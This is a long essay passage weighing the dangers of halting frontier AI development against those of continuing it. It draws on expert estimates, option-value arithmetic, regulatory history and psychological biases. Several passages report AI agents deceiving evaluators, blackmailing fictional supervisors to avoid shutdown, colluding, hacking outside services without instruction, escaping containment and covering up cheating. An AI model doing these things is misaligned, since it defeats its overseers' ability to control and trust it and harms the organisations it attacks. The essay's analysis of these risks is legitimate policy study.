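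A halt could cause permanent stagnation only if it never ended. Grace thinks this is unlikely, because people would not forget a technology as useful as AI. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart once a pause had scared investors away. But investors lost interest in AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and returned both times. wolajacy also expects improvements in computing to advance AI in the long run, which makes a long delay more likely than a permanent one. Laws may be harder to reverse than a loss of investment. The United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973 and kept the ban for more than fifty years.

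By these criteria, stagnation is the most speculative danger on the list, followed closely by a rival's recklessness. A preventable pandemic is harder to rank, because the evidence for the pandemic risk itself is stronger than the evidence about what AI would do to reduce it.

A danger can have good evidence behind it and still be unlikely. Astronomers understand asteroid impacts better than anyone understands AI takeover, and because of that understanding they know that a large impact in the next century is very unlikely. The table therefore helps readers decide which dangers meet a minimum standard of evidence, but it does not rank them by probability.

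### What experts disagree about

Expert opinion on AI takeover is unusually divided. The New York Times piece *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* points out that epidemiologists agree a pandemic could happen and astrophysicists agree an asteroid could strike, while AI researchers have argued for a decade without agreeing on which dangers are real.

*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. But Hooker says extinction "isn't a credible risk". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the danger of an AI takeover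 is overblown and worries more about a few organisations controlling AI, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

These people are not all answering the same question. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, and Williams's assumes that nobody slows down. Surveys are more comparable, but the wording still affects the results. In TVW's programme, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says the median answer in a survey by the research group AI Impacts was "something like a 10% chance" of AI killing everyone. In the group's 2023 survey, the median was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

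People who work on AI safety may have chosen the job because they were already worried, and people who sell AI have money at stake. Their estimates of the danger from AI are still evidence that it deserves investigation. There are far fewer estimates of the chance that a halt would cause a catastrophe, so critics of a halt cannot claim expert agreement either.

### What the 2026 incidents add

Before 2026, much of the evidence that AI might resist control came from controlled simulations. In some, models tried to deceive evaluators or blackmailed fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down. The incidents of 2026 affected real organisations. Ruwitch (2026), in *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*, describes how OpenAI's agents secretly worked together and hacked the start-up Hugging Face without being told to. According to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'*, OpenAI's models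 had broken into RubyGems, an online coding service, months earlier, and Anthropic and Meta also reported autonomous cyberattacks by their agents.

The incidents are evidence that agents can break instructions, cooperate and get past containment, but not that any agent wanted to harm humanity, could have survived a determined attempt to shut it down, or could have killed anyone. Estimating how often such failures happen would also require knowing how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

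Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is sceptical of predictions of extinction, finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition. But it still finds reason for concern in how the agents broke instructions and covered up cheating. AI takeover does not require volition in any deep sense, because a program that pursues a badly chosen goal can do damage whether or not it wants anything.

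The more surprising the incidents would be if AI were fairly easy to control, the more they should change someone's mind. Suppose a person gives AI takeover a 10% chance and thinks incidents like these are twice as likely in a world heading for takeover as in one that is not. Her odds should move from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. If she thinks poor security would have produced the same incidents in either world, her estimate should not change.

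No comparable evidence about a long halt appeared in 2026, because nobody tried one. Individual companies paused for weeks, which is far too little to test whether a halt leads to stagnation or leaves people without defences. People can therefore study accidents from development, while the dangers of a halt remain hypothetical. Counting precursors without allowing for this difference makes development look worse simply because people have tried it.

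### Pandemics have a record and AI extinction has none

Critics of a halt can reply that there is more historical evidence for the risks of a halt than for the risks of AI. The influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 and the Covid-19 pandemic each killed about a million people or more, and no AI system has come close to doing so. Four respiratory pandemics in 108 years is one every 27 years, which implies a chance of about 31% that another will begin during a ten-year halt.

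The record applies only to the first step, though. The danger of a halt is that a pandemic kills people whom more capable AI, and nothing else, would have saved. If there is a 1% chance that AI would make the difference in such a pandemic, the ten-year risk from the halt is about 0.3%. If there is a 30% chance, it is about 9%. Records of past pandemics cannot narrow that range. A pandemic that kills a million people is also much less severe than the catastrophes that motivate the unquantifiability rule.

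The argument that AI could take over has the same weakness as the argument that a halt could be catastrophic. In both, people have observed an early step and have to guess about the later ones. There are now records of agents escaping from tests, but none of AI that could overpower humanity.

### The safety engineers' complaint

Some safety specialists think advocates of a pause need measurements to support their case. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told *WIRED* that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation, according to Mediafax. She also warns that using current models to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures.

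HeadTopics' *AI開発一時停止への懐疑論* gives a longer version of the complaint from an unnamed safety engineer, who says that advocates of a pause leave "safe enough" vague and do not estimate how many people could die. The engineer says they should list the separate risks and the defence each one needs. The engineer also calls them inconsistent for comparing AI to nuclear weapons while rejecting the risk assessment methods that engineers developed for nuclear technology.

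The charge of inconsistency is weak, because someone can believe that AI could do as much harm as nuclear weapons without believing that engineers can measure the danger in the same way. The demand to consider each risk separately is more useful, because defending against stolen models differs from defending against engineered viruses, and some of these defences do not require a halt.

The lack of data is not an argument for development, however. Before regulators license a nuclear plant, the operator must show that its chance of failure is low. Safety engineering therefore gives some support to the unquantifiability rule, even though it undermines confident claims that AI will probably kill everyone. Critics of a halt lack measurements too, since nobody has estimated from data how many catastrophes more capable AI would prevent.

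A commenter on the online essay *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* makes a similar point. Responding to the question of how anyone would know when it was safe to end a pause, the commenter says that developers who keep scaling up their models also have to know whether it is safe to continue. The commenter adds that the only extra evidence they get from scaling is whether people are still alive. This exaggerates, because developers can also learn from smaller failures, but those failures may not show how a far more capable system would behave.

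### How much evidence is enough?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. Price argues that wrongly ignoring such a risk could kill eight billion people, so anyone who dismisses it needs very strong evidence that they are right.

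One of Price's examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers thought the chance was about 1 in 100. Price suggests a far stricter standard for AI. His very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of extinction is commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, roughly one per 10 million flights.

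Price presents his principle as a general rule of safety, and it applies equally to the dangers of a halt, which he does not discuss. If a halt could leave humanity without a defence against a pathogen capable of killing everyone, ignoring that danger could also lead to eight billion deaths. The standard of evidence is somewhat higher for a pandemic that would leave survivors, because less is at stake. That gives supporters of a halt a small advantage, since most of the catastrophes they fear are worse than most of the ones a halt might cause.

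The principle also needs a lower limit. If the tolerable risk shrank in proportion to the number of lives at stake, a standard of 1 in 100,000 for the seven people aboard *Challenger* would become about 1 in 114 trillion for eight billion people. Almost any story about AI or a halt would then deserve attention, including those that fail Hansson's tests.

A danger can be worth taking seriously without justifying every measure against it. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. They can do this because keeping a healthy patient for tests does little harm. If the next step were surgery instead of tests, doctors would want better evidence first. Weak evidence of AI takeover is therefore enough to justify research, inspections and perhaps a short pause, but a halt of several decades needs stronger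 evidence because it could do serious harm if the alarm turned out to be false.

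## Is a halt more recoverable than a catastrophe?

Supporters of a halt can also reply that a mistaken halt would be easier to reverse than a catastrophe. Governments can lift a halt that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can undo human extinction. On this view, people who do not know which choice is more dangerous should wait, because they can still build more capable AI later.

The reply compares the decision to halt with the worst result of development. People can recover from many AI accidents, including those of 2026. Governments may find it easy to lift a halt, but that would not undo everything that had happened during it. It would not bring back people killed by an engineered virus, or take power away from a rival that had used its lead to dominate other countries.

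### The value of waiting

Economists use the term option value for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how it should affect irreversible decisions. Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam. If it builds now, it can never get the valley back, but if it waits, it can still build later. If it will learn something useful in the meantime, it should build now only if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs by at least the value of the option it would lose. This holds even if the government is not averse to risk.

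Sunstein, discussing this argument in relation to climate change, points out that both choices can be irreversible. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and a country that closes its power stations early cannot get back the money it loses by doing so.

A simple example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that safe advanced AI has a value of 1, life without advanced AI 0.6 and catastrophe 0, and that advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Going ahead is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. Suppose also that researchers would find out during a halt whether AI is safe, and that governments would lift the halt if it is and keep it otherwise. The halt is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96.

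The extra 0.06 is the option value. But if the halt becomes permanent whatever the researchers find, it is worth only 0.6. If the chance of that is *q*, the halt is worth 0.96 − 0.36*q*, which is more than 0.90 only if *q* is below one in six.

Real research would be less reliable. It might miss a danger, or condemn AI that is in fact safe. Both errors lower the chance of permanence that people should accept:

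| Chance of detecting dangerous AI | Chance of condemning safe AI | Value of a halt that can be lifted | Highest acceptable *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.96 | 1 in 6 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.93 | 1 in 11 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.912 | 1 in 26 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.894 | None |

In the last case, people would do better to ignore the research than to follow it, because only 36% of its warnings would be correct. With these values, giving up advanced AI makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is above 40%.

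Researchers could also use a halt to make AI safer. If they cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 4%, the halt would again be worth 0.96. If they cut it only to 7%, the halt would be worth 0.93, and the highest acceptable *q* would fall to one in eleven.

The result depends even more on the assumed 10% chance of catastrophe. With perfect learning, the highest acceptable *q* is about 1.5% if that chance is 1%, and 64% if it is 30%. If it is 40% or more, even a permanent halt is at least as good as going ahead. Defenders of the unquantifiability rule say that nobody can credibly choose between these figures. They can still say that waiting has some value, but not whether that value outweighs the risk that the halt becomes permanent.

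Developers also train one model after another, rather than taking the single irreversible step that the example assumes. Governments could therefore let them continue for now and stop them later, provided they act before a model is too dangerous to contain, but they have to prepare for this. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan 2026) reports on a July statement in which employees asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the American talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, and describes the aim as creating option value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls such preparation "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

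Option value is therefore a good reason to prepare for a halt, even for people who think it is too early to start one. But nobody knows how long they can wait before a halt would come too late.

### Do temporary halts become permanent?

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, the 2023 essay that warns of a global police state, Matthew Barnett also argues that a temporary halt might never end. He gives a 10–50% chance that governments will delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end date. They could pass an open-ended ban, keep extending a temporary one, or tighten ordinary regulation until companies give up, as he thinks happened to nuclear power in the United States.

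Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary halt by default. If companies have to prove that a system is safe, he doubts they could do it in six months, or perhaps even in decades, since the system might hide its intentions from the people testing it. People might also defend the halt because they fear for their jobs or like things as they are.

In the worked example, a demand for proof has the same effect as a high rate of false alarms, because it blocks safe AI as well as dangerous AI. Carlsmith makes a similar criticism of campaigners who want formal proof or near-total consensus before a halt ends. He thinks governments should keep weighing the benefits of further delay against its downsides. He also mentions sunset clauses, under which a halt would end on a set date unless governments renewed it. These would make a permanent halt less likely, but the halt might expire before researchers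 had learned enough.

A commenter under Barnett's essay thinks a decades-long pause would be worthwhile if it gave even a 20% chance of becoming 80% sure that AI was safe. That could be right for someone who starts out thinking catastrophe is more likely than not, but the argument doesn't work for someone who starts out putting the chance at 10%, because she is already 90% sure that AI is safe.

Barnett's 10–50% and the limit of one in six measure different things. His figure includes halts that end after 20 or 50 years, and bans that nobody meant to be temporary. He mentions the possibility that people never build advanced AI, but does not find it particularly plausible.

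His historical examples give mixed evidence on whether a halt is easy to reverse. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed them under safety rules within about two years. In 2014 the American government stopped funding some research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. It lifted that pause in 2017, then ordered a new one in 2025.

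Two of Barnett's examples of moratoriums that hardened into bans are weaker than they look. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed testing and set off the largest bomb ever before a treaty banned tests above ground in 1963. Germany closed its older reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed all its reactors by 2023. However, it had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and had postponed the closures only the year before the accident. National bans on human cloning and on heritable changes to human genes fit his argument better, since it is unclear whether governments will ever lift them.

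*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a reply to Barnett, adds more cases, such as research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). Most of its evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, which supports Barnett's claim that a halt could last a long time. But the reply uses them to argue that long halts do little damage. Nuclear regulation in the United States, for example, probably slowed growth somewhat while other industries carried on. Someone who learned in 1978 that Americans would build no new nuclear plants until 2023 might have predicted a war or an economic collapse.

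If nuclear power is a good guide to AI, life without advanced AI deserves a value above 0.6. At 0.9, a permanent halt would be worth as much as going ahead, so its permanence would not be a concern. But the comparison is imperfect, because coal and gas could supply the same electricity as nuclear power. It is less clear what could replace AI that does research by itself, especially once the world's population starts to shrink.

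Another part of the reply is that force alone probably could not sustain a halt for a thousand years, because each generation would have to persuade the next to keep it. This makes a permanent halt unlikely, but it does little to reassure anyone worried about a halt of 50 years.

### Halts that collapse

A halt might also end too soon. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would take a little over two years to catch up with a halted frontier, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. He expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a halt, however. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of maintaining the halt for at least a few years, but has serious doubts that it could do so for decades.

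A halt that collapses is less bad than one that becomes permanent, but the risk of collapse can still make a halt a mistake. Suppose a halt has a 10% chance of becoming permanent and a 30% chance of collapsing before researchers learn anything. If a collapse returns people to the choice they faced before, the halt is worth 0.906, slightly more than going ahead. If a collapse leaves a reckless project in the lead, an outcome worth 0.8, the halt is worth 0.876, which is less than going ahead.

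An international halt would probably be harder to lift in an orderly way than a national one. Before a company resumed training, inspectors would have to examine its evidence that the next model was safe, and that evidence might contain valuable technical secrets. A national regulator can keep such secrets from the company's competitors. Carlsmith thinks the United States would be much less willing to trust an international body whose staff might pass the secrets to China. If the countries could not agree on how to approve new models, they would have to continue the halt or break the agreement.

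### Restarting after a pause

Barnett also warns that AI could advance suddenly once a halt ended. If companies keep buying chips during a pause, they will have far more computing power at the end than at the start, which he and Carlsmith call an overhang. Barnett adds that governments might foresee the jump and refuse to lift the halt, making it more likely to become permanent.

The computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, developers would have 16 times as much after a two-year pause. They could then make that jump in a single training run, whereas without the pause they would have reached the same level in several steps and could have studied the models along the way.

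The resulting model would probably arrive no earlier than it would have without the pause, so an overhang alone does not make a pause worse than no pause. The danger is that people would not get to see the smaller failures of the models in between. A regulator could reduce this danger by limiting the size of training runs after the restart. If the limit doubled every three months, a 16-fold increase would take a year. Companies might also buy fewer chips during a long halt, although they would still need them to run existing models.

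Gan's November 2026 model shows how much depends on the rules after a restart. It covers the 18 months that AI takes, at full speed, to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost all intellectual work. In the model, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable, and safety research. After a one-year pause, the company has four times as much computing power as before. It can then make the same progress in the same 18 months with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves far more for safety research.

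If the company went back to using half, it would progress much faster. If four times as much computing power doubles the speed of research, the 18 months would shrink to about 11 under Gan's equations, so a 12-month pause would delay the end of the period by only about five months.

Gan prefers to put all computing power into safety research first, and then repeat the original path with whatever computing power that requires. In his main example, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers receive no services for the first two years, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received.

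The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, and is a judgement rather than a measurement. The model also doesn't include a rival, and only requires that no stage of progress arrive more than 12 months late. The result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's example, a policy can keep the monthly risk below his ceiling and meet the deadline only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as he assumes. The table above has a similar limitation, because nobody knows how much researchers would learn during a halt.

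Researchers might learn less under some kinds of pause. The first option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing ones. Compliance would be relatively simple to check, but the requirement would leave no computing power for safety research.

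The AI Futures Project's larger plan is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 and described as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the plan begins with a worldwide pause on new training runs while each country declares its computing infrastructure. Training resumes after long negotiations, and companies then have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

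The pause is therefore only the opening stage. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios' *First look* that he wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo told Semafor that they are "not exactly de-growthers". According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans in the scenario are in paid work by the mid-2030s, so people have advanced AI before 2040. This removes much of the harm of waiting, and gradual progress avoids a sudden jump at the end. But the plan depends on governments staying in control of AI that is already very capable.

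*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that the plan tries to keep progress reversible through measures such as "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Carlsmith makes a similar-sounding suggestion, to build approved data centres where other countries could attack them if the agreement broke down. That might discourage cheating, but it would also give each country a reason to fear a first strike.

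Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement have debated what the plan should restrict. One objects that computing power would keep growing while governments held back better algorithms, so a single algorithmic breakthrough would have a much larger effect. Another would prefer to restrict chips and let algorithms improve slowly, which might buy 15 to 30 years. Restricting chips would leave less unused computing power, but small secret projects would become more dangerous as algorithms improved. A third says the project expects the treaty to break down eventually, and so supports slowing AI only as far as this lets safety research get ahead.

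### The company pauses of 2026

Some companies stopped and restarted training in 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), says it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September until it had further safeguards.

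These pauses show that a company can stop some of its training and start again within weeks. They are weak evidence of whether governments would lift a halt. The companies chose when to stop and when to resume, paused only part of their work, and had competitors who could gain on them every week. A company in that position is more likely to resume too early than too late, because it is losing ground. A state-enforced halt would stop competitors too, which removes much of the pressure to resume, and ending it might take an act of Congress or the consent of a rival government.

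### Civilisation and the people alive now

Whether a delay is recoverable also depends on whether we consider humanity as a whole or individual people. If a halt delayed superintelligence from 2030 to 2060 and it then went well, a civilisation that might last for millions of years would have lost very little. But someone who died in 2045 of a disease that AI would have cured could never benefit.

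According to Carlsmith, Bostrom finds that if only the interests of people now alive count, even a perfectly run halt is usually worthwhile for a few years at most. Without superintelligence, these people will all die within a normal lifespan, so they gain from waiting only if the danger from AI falls quickly enough to make up for the chance that they die first. This is true even if the danger starts at 99%.

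Carlsmith calls leaving out future people "a morally glaring omission". Once he includes them, he thinks a well-run halt of at least a few years, and possibly much longer, would probably be worthwhile, because he expects researchers to make the easiest safety improvements first. Civilisation could also end from other causes during a halt, but the yearly chance of that is much lower than the yearly chance that any one person dies.

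The worked example therefore needs different numbers under the two ways of valuing the future. On an impersonal view, a halt counts as permanent only if people never build advanced AI, which even Barnett thinks is unlikely. On a person-affecting view, a halt is effectively permanent for everyone who dies before it ends, so Barnett's 10–50% would include many halts that count as permanent. A person who expects safe AI to extend her life many times over might also value life without it at 0.1 instead of 0.6. With perfect learning and a 10% chance of catastrophe, the highest acceptable chance that a halt is permanent would then fall from one in six to about one in eighty.

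## Which option counts as the risky act

People who recommend waiting usually treat training as the risky act and a halt as the precaution of not acting. Critics treat the halt as the risky act, because companies are already training more capable models and a government that stopped them would be changing course. Each view depends on a baseline, the course of events against which people judge whether an option adds or removes risk.

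### Three baselines

One baseline is the world before advanced AI. Climate negotiators use a similar baseline when they aim to limit warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. Another is the present course, in which companies keep training and a halt is the intervention. American agencies normally use this baseline when they assess a proposed regulation, comparing the world with the rule to the world without it. The third is the best available alternative. On this baseline, an option adds risk if people could have chosen something safer.

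Suppose the chance of extinction over the next century would be 2% without advanced AI. With continued development, AI has a 9% chance of causing extinction but halves the risk from everything else, for a total of 10%. A halt leaves the 2% unchanged and adds 1% through secret projects and the abuse of enforcement powers, for a total of 3%. A halt that exempts defensive tools lowers the total to 2.5%. These figures are invented, and adding them ignores a small overlap between the risks.

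| Baseline | Continuing to train | Halting without exemptions | Who departs from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| World before advanced AI (2%) | Adds 8 points | Adds 1 point | Mainly developers |
| Present course (10%) | Adds nothing | Removes 7 points | Governments that impose a halt |
| Best available alternative (2.5%) | Adds 7.5 points | Adds half a point | Anyone who rejects the exemptions |

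Training is 7 points more dangerous than the halt in every row, because changing the baseline changes both figures by the same amount. Anyone who compares the two options directly can therefore ignore the baseline. The baseline matters only under rules that treat added risk differently from risk that was already there. The unquantifiability rule is one such rule because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act.

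The baseline also determines which dangers count as effects of the halt. If a pandemic kills people whom AI would have saved, their deaths belong to the original 2% on the first baseline, and the halt has made nothing worse. On the second, the halt has taken away a protection they would have had. A supporter of the rule can therefore dismiss lost defences by choosing one baseline, and a critic can bring them back by choosing the other, although neither has learned anything about pandemics. (Whether it is morally worse to impose a danger than to withhold a protection is a separate question.)

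The first baseline needs a date, because a halt that began in 2026 would preserve a world with very capable models already in use, not the world of 2016. The second baseline changes with each new model, which becomes part of the present course and makes the next one look like business as usual. It also gives each company an excuse. If five companies are about to train similar models, each can say that the other four would go ahead anyway and that its own model adds almost nothing.

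The best available alternative avoids these problems and is the most suitable baseline for a decision, because people can choose only between futures that are still possible. But using it requires a list of realistic options and some idea of how dangerous each one is. Defenders of the unquantifiability rule say that nobody knows, even roughly, how dangerous each option is.

### Old hazards and new ones

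Huber (1983) explains in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* that American law has long treated old hazards differently from new ones. Agencies set standards for old hazards, such as a chemical that factories have used for decades. An agency needs evidence of harm and usually has to consider the cost, and companies can carry on as before until it acts. Agencies screen new hazards, such as a food additive or a nuclear reactor. The company has to show that its product is safe before using or selling it, and it pays for the tests and the delay. If testing a pesticide costs $20 million and the company expects to earn $19 million from it, the pesticide will never reach the market, even if it is completely safe.

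New-source bias is the habit of regulating new sources of risk more strictly than equally or more dangerous existing ones. It can raise total risk, because new products often replace old ones. Before plastic bottles came into use, exploding glass bottles injured tens of thousands of Americans a year, according to Huber. The Food and Drug Administration still banned bottles made of one plastic, acrylonitrile, because small amounts of a carcinogen leached into the drink. The law did not allow the agency to consider whether glass was more dangerous.

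Manufacturers soon switched to another plastic, PET, so the ban did not keep people using glass for long. The damage a ban does depends on what else is available, so it matters a lot whether narrow AI could replace frontier AI.

Electricity is a more serious example. The Manhattan Institute's *Who Will Protect Us from Our Protectors?* says that American coal plants probably killed 500 people a year, through mining accidents and air pollution, while nuclear plants had killed almost nobody. Yet old coal plants escaped many rules that applied to new ones, and new nuclear plants faced strict screening. The figure for coal now looks far too low. Lucas Henneman and colleagues, in a 2023 paper in *Science*, attributed about 460,000 deaths among older Americans between 1999 and 2020 to pollution from coal plants, or roughly 21,000 a year.

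Comparisons with old hazards can also overstate the old hazard. The same essay suggests that the FDA's eight-year delay in approving the sweetener aspartame may have caused several thousand cancers, because people kept using saccharin. In 2000 the American government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens, after scientists found that it caused tumours in rats through a process that does not apply to people.

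A badly designed halt could have the same fault as the rules on coal. Read literally, the ban on fine-tuning in the Sanders and Casar bill would prevent a company from retraining a model to fix a dangerous flaw, while people kept using the flawed version. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is better in this respect because it permits some further training of existing models.

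Huber reports two common defences of stricter screening and disputes both. The first is that new hazards are cheaper to stop, because nobody has to rebuild a factory or give up a familiar product. He replies that stopping them also deprives people of benefits, but those people often don't know it. For example, patients may not realise that a drug available in Europe would have helped them.

The other defence is that people understand new hazards less well. Huber answers that knowledge of old hazards, such as asbestos and wood fires, also has large gaps. That is true, but scientists who disagree about the details of asbestos can still use a century of death records to put some limit on how dangerous it can be, and they have no such records for superintelligence.

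Huber also claims that new technologies are almost always safer than the ones they replace, and *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law* says this is true on average. That average offers little reassurance when a single exception could be catastrophic. Chlorofluorocarbons replaced poisonous refrigerants and were much safer for the people who handled them, but they damaged the ozone layer.

He proposes having one agency compare all the products that do the same job, such as coal and nuclear plants. This would work well for self-driving cars, because regulators could compare their crashes with those of human drivers. It is harder to apply to superintelligence, which might reduce some old dangers, such as pandemics, but losing control of it would add a danger rather than replace one. New-source bias is therefore a better objection to strict rules for ordinary AI products than to a halt on frontier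 AI.

New hazards also become old ones, which are harder to ban. Saccharin had been on sale for almost a century when the FDA proposed banning it in 1977, and Congress overruled the agency. AI will gain the same kind of protection as more companies and voters come to depend on it. Supporters of a halt can argue that this is a reason to act early. Huber warns that when regulation comes early, people cannot yet see what they would lose. Nineteenth-century campaigners for a ban on vaccination, for example, could hardly have foreseen the eradication of smallpox.

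### Biases against AI and in favour of it

Sunstein offers five psychological explanations for why people who call for precaution overlook some of the dangers. The first is loss aversion, which means that losses from the status quo feel worse than missed gains of the same size. In experiments, people who have just been given a coffee mug value it far more than people who weren't given one. Similarly, people may care more about the jobs AI destroys than about the cures a halt delays.

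Believing that nature is benevolent has a similar effect, because it makes the world seem safe until people interfere with it. Sunstein cites an estimate that radiation causes 1,265 cancer deaths a year in England, only 25 of them from human sources. Someone who assumes that the world without advanced AI is safe may forget that natural pandemics would continue.

People also judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. They buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and gradually stop as the memory fades. Films have made an AI takeover easier to picture than a loss from halting AI, such as a vaccine that is never invented.

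When a danger is frightening enough, people may hardly consider its probability. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. For the same chances of a painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. If people react to extinction as they do to the shock, they may want much the same precautions whether the probability of extinction is 10% or 0.1%.

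The last explanation is neglect of side effects. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a computer-simulated region. Many fixed one problem but caused a disaster elsewhere, for instance by adding cattle until they overgrazed the land. People can show the same neglect in opinion polls. In the late 1990s, 59% of Americans supported the Kyoto treaty on climate change, but 52% said they would not support it if it cost the average household an extra $50 a month. A poll about halting AI could mislead in the same way if it did not mention the drawbacks of halting.

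None of this shows that the danger from AI is small. Sunstein thought the facts justified strict controls on greenhouse gases, even if biases had helped make those controls popular. The biases are a reason to check whether people have overlooked any dangers.

Other biases favour continuing AI development. Sunstein lists short-sightedness, unrealistic optimism and the habit of dismissing a danger to avoid anxiety. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, adds that people give more weight to what they can observe now, such as profits from AI products, than to distant or hypothetical harms, such as AI escaping human control.

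Once an industry is established, loss aversion also begins to weigh against a halt. Investors who have paid for data centres and workers who rely on AI would experience a halt as a loss. An established industry can also defend itself by encouraging doubts about the evidence, as tobacco companies did, helping to delay action on smoking for years.

### The reversal test

In a 2006 paper on enhancing human intelligence, Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for status quo bias. The test is to ask someone who thinks increasing something would be bad whether reducing it would also be bad. If they say yes, they have to explain why the present amount is about right. If they can't, they probably prefer it just because it is what people are used to.

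Someone who opposes slowing AI down but thinks it would be reckless to double its pace is defending the present pace. That pace depends on how many chips factories can make, how much investors will spend and how closely companies compete. Nobody chose it because it was safe. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these factors produced the best possible pace, so this person needs a reason to think they did. An enthusiast who wants AI to advance as fast as possible and a campaigner who wants it to stop could both be wrong, but neither needs such a reason, because neither is defending the present pace.

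The test is harder for the campaigner if we apply it to AI's capability instead of its pace. A halt would hold capability roughly where it was when the halt began. If more capable AI would be too dangerous, would less capable AI be better than what people have now? If so, governments should withdraw some existing models as well. If not, the campaigner has to explain why the limit belongs just above the best current model.

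The campaigner can reasonably answer that people have seen how current models fail but know much less about the next generation, and that many businesses and laboratories would suffer if governments withdrew tools they rely on. Bostrom and Ord accept that the risks and burdens of change can be good reasons to keep things as they are. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, likewise calls the fear of side effects from altering the status quo "salutary". But experience with current models supports the campaigner's answer only if those models have proved reasonably safe, and the escapes of 2026 count against that.

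Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal. A poison in the water supply is about to reduce everyone's intelligence, and people offset it with a permanent medical treatment. Years later the poison disappears, so people will become more intelligent than they were at the start. Someone who opposed enhancement but thinks it would be wrong to prevent this gain has a reason to believe that higher intelligence is good and that her opposition came from attachment to the status quo.

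In a similar but simpler thought experiment about AI, an earthquake destroys half the world's capacity to make advanced chips, and AI progress slows by half everywhere. Leaving aside the other damage, should governments spend heavily to restore the old pace? If a critic of slowing down says no, she must object to how governments would slow AI rather than to the slower pace itself. She might worry that one country would slow down alone or that inspectors would gain too much power. If she says yes, she has to show that the benefits of speed are worth the danger. A supporter of a halt who says yes has to explain why she wants governments to slow AI down by law.

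### One model at a time, one day at a time

A baseline does not settle how much to count as a single act. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh draws on Thoma's *Time for caution* (2022) to apply this problem to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. She emphasises that a precautionary principle does not specify whether to judge one model or the whole series. It might allow each model but forbid the series, as in the earlier example of the regulator who approved training runs one at a time.

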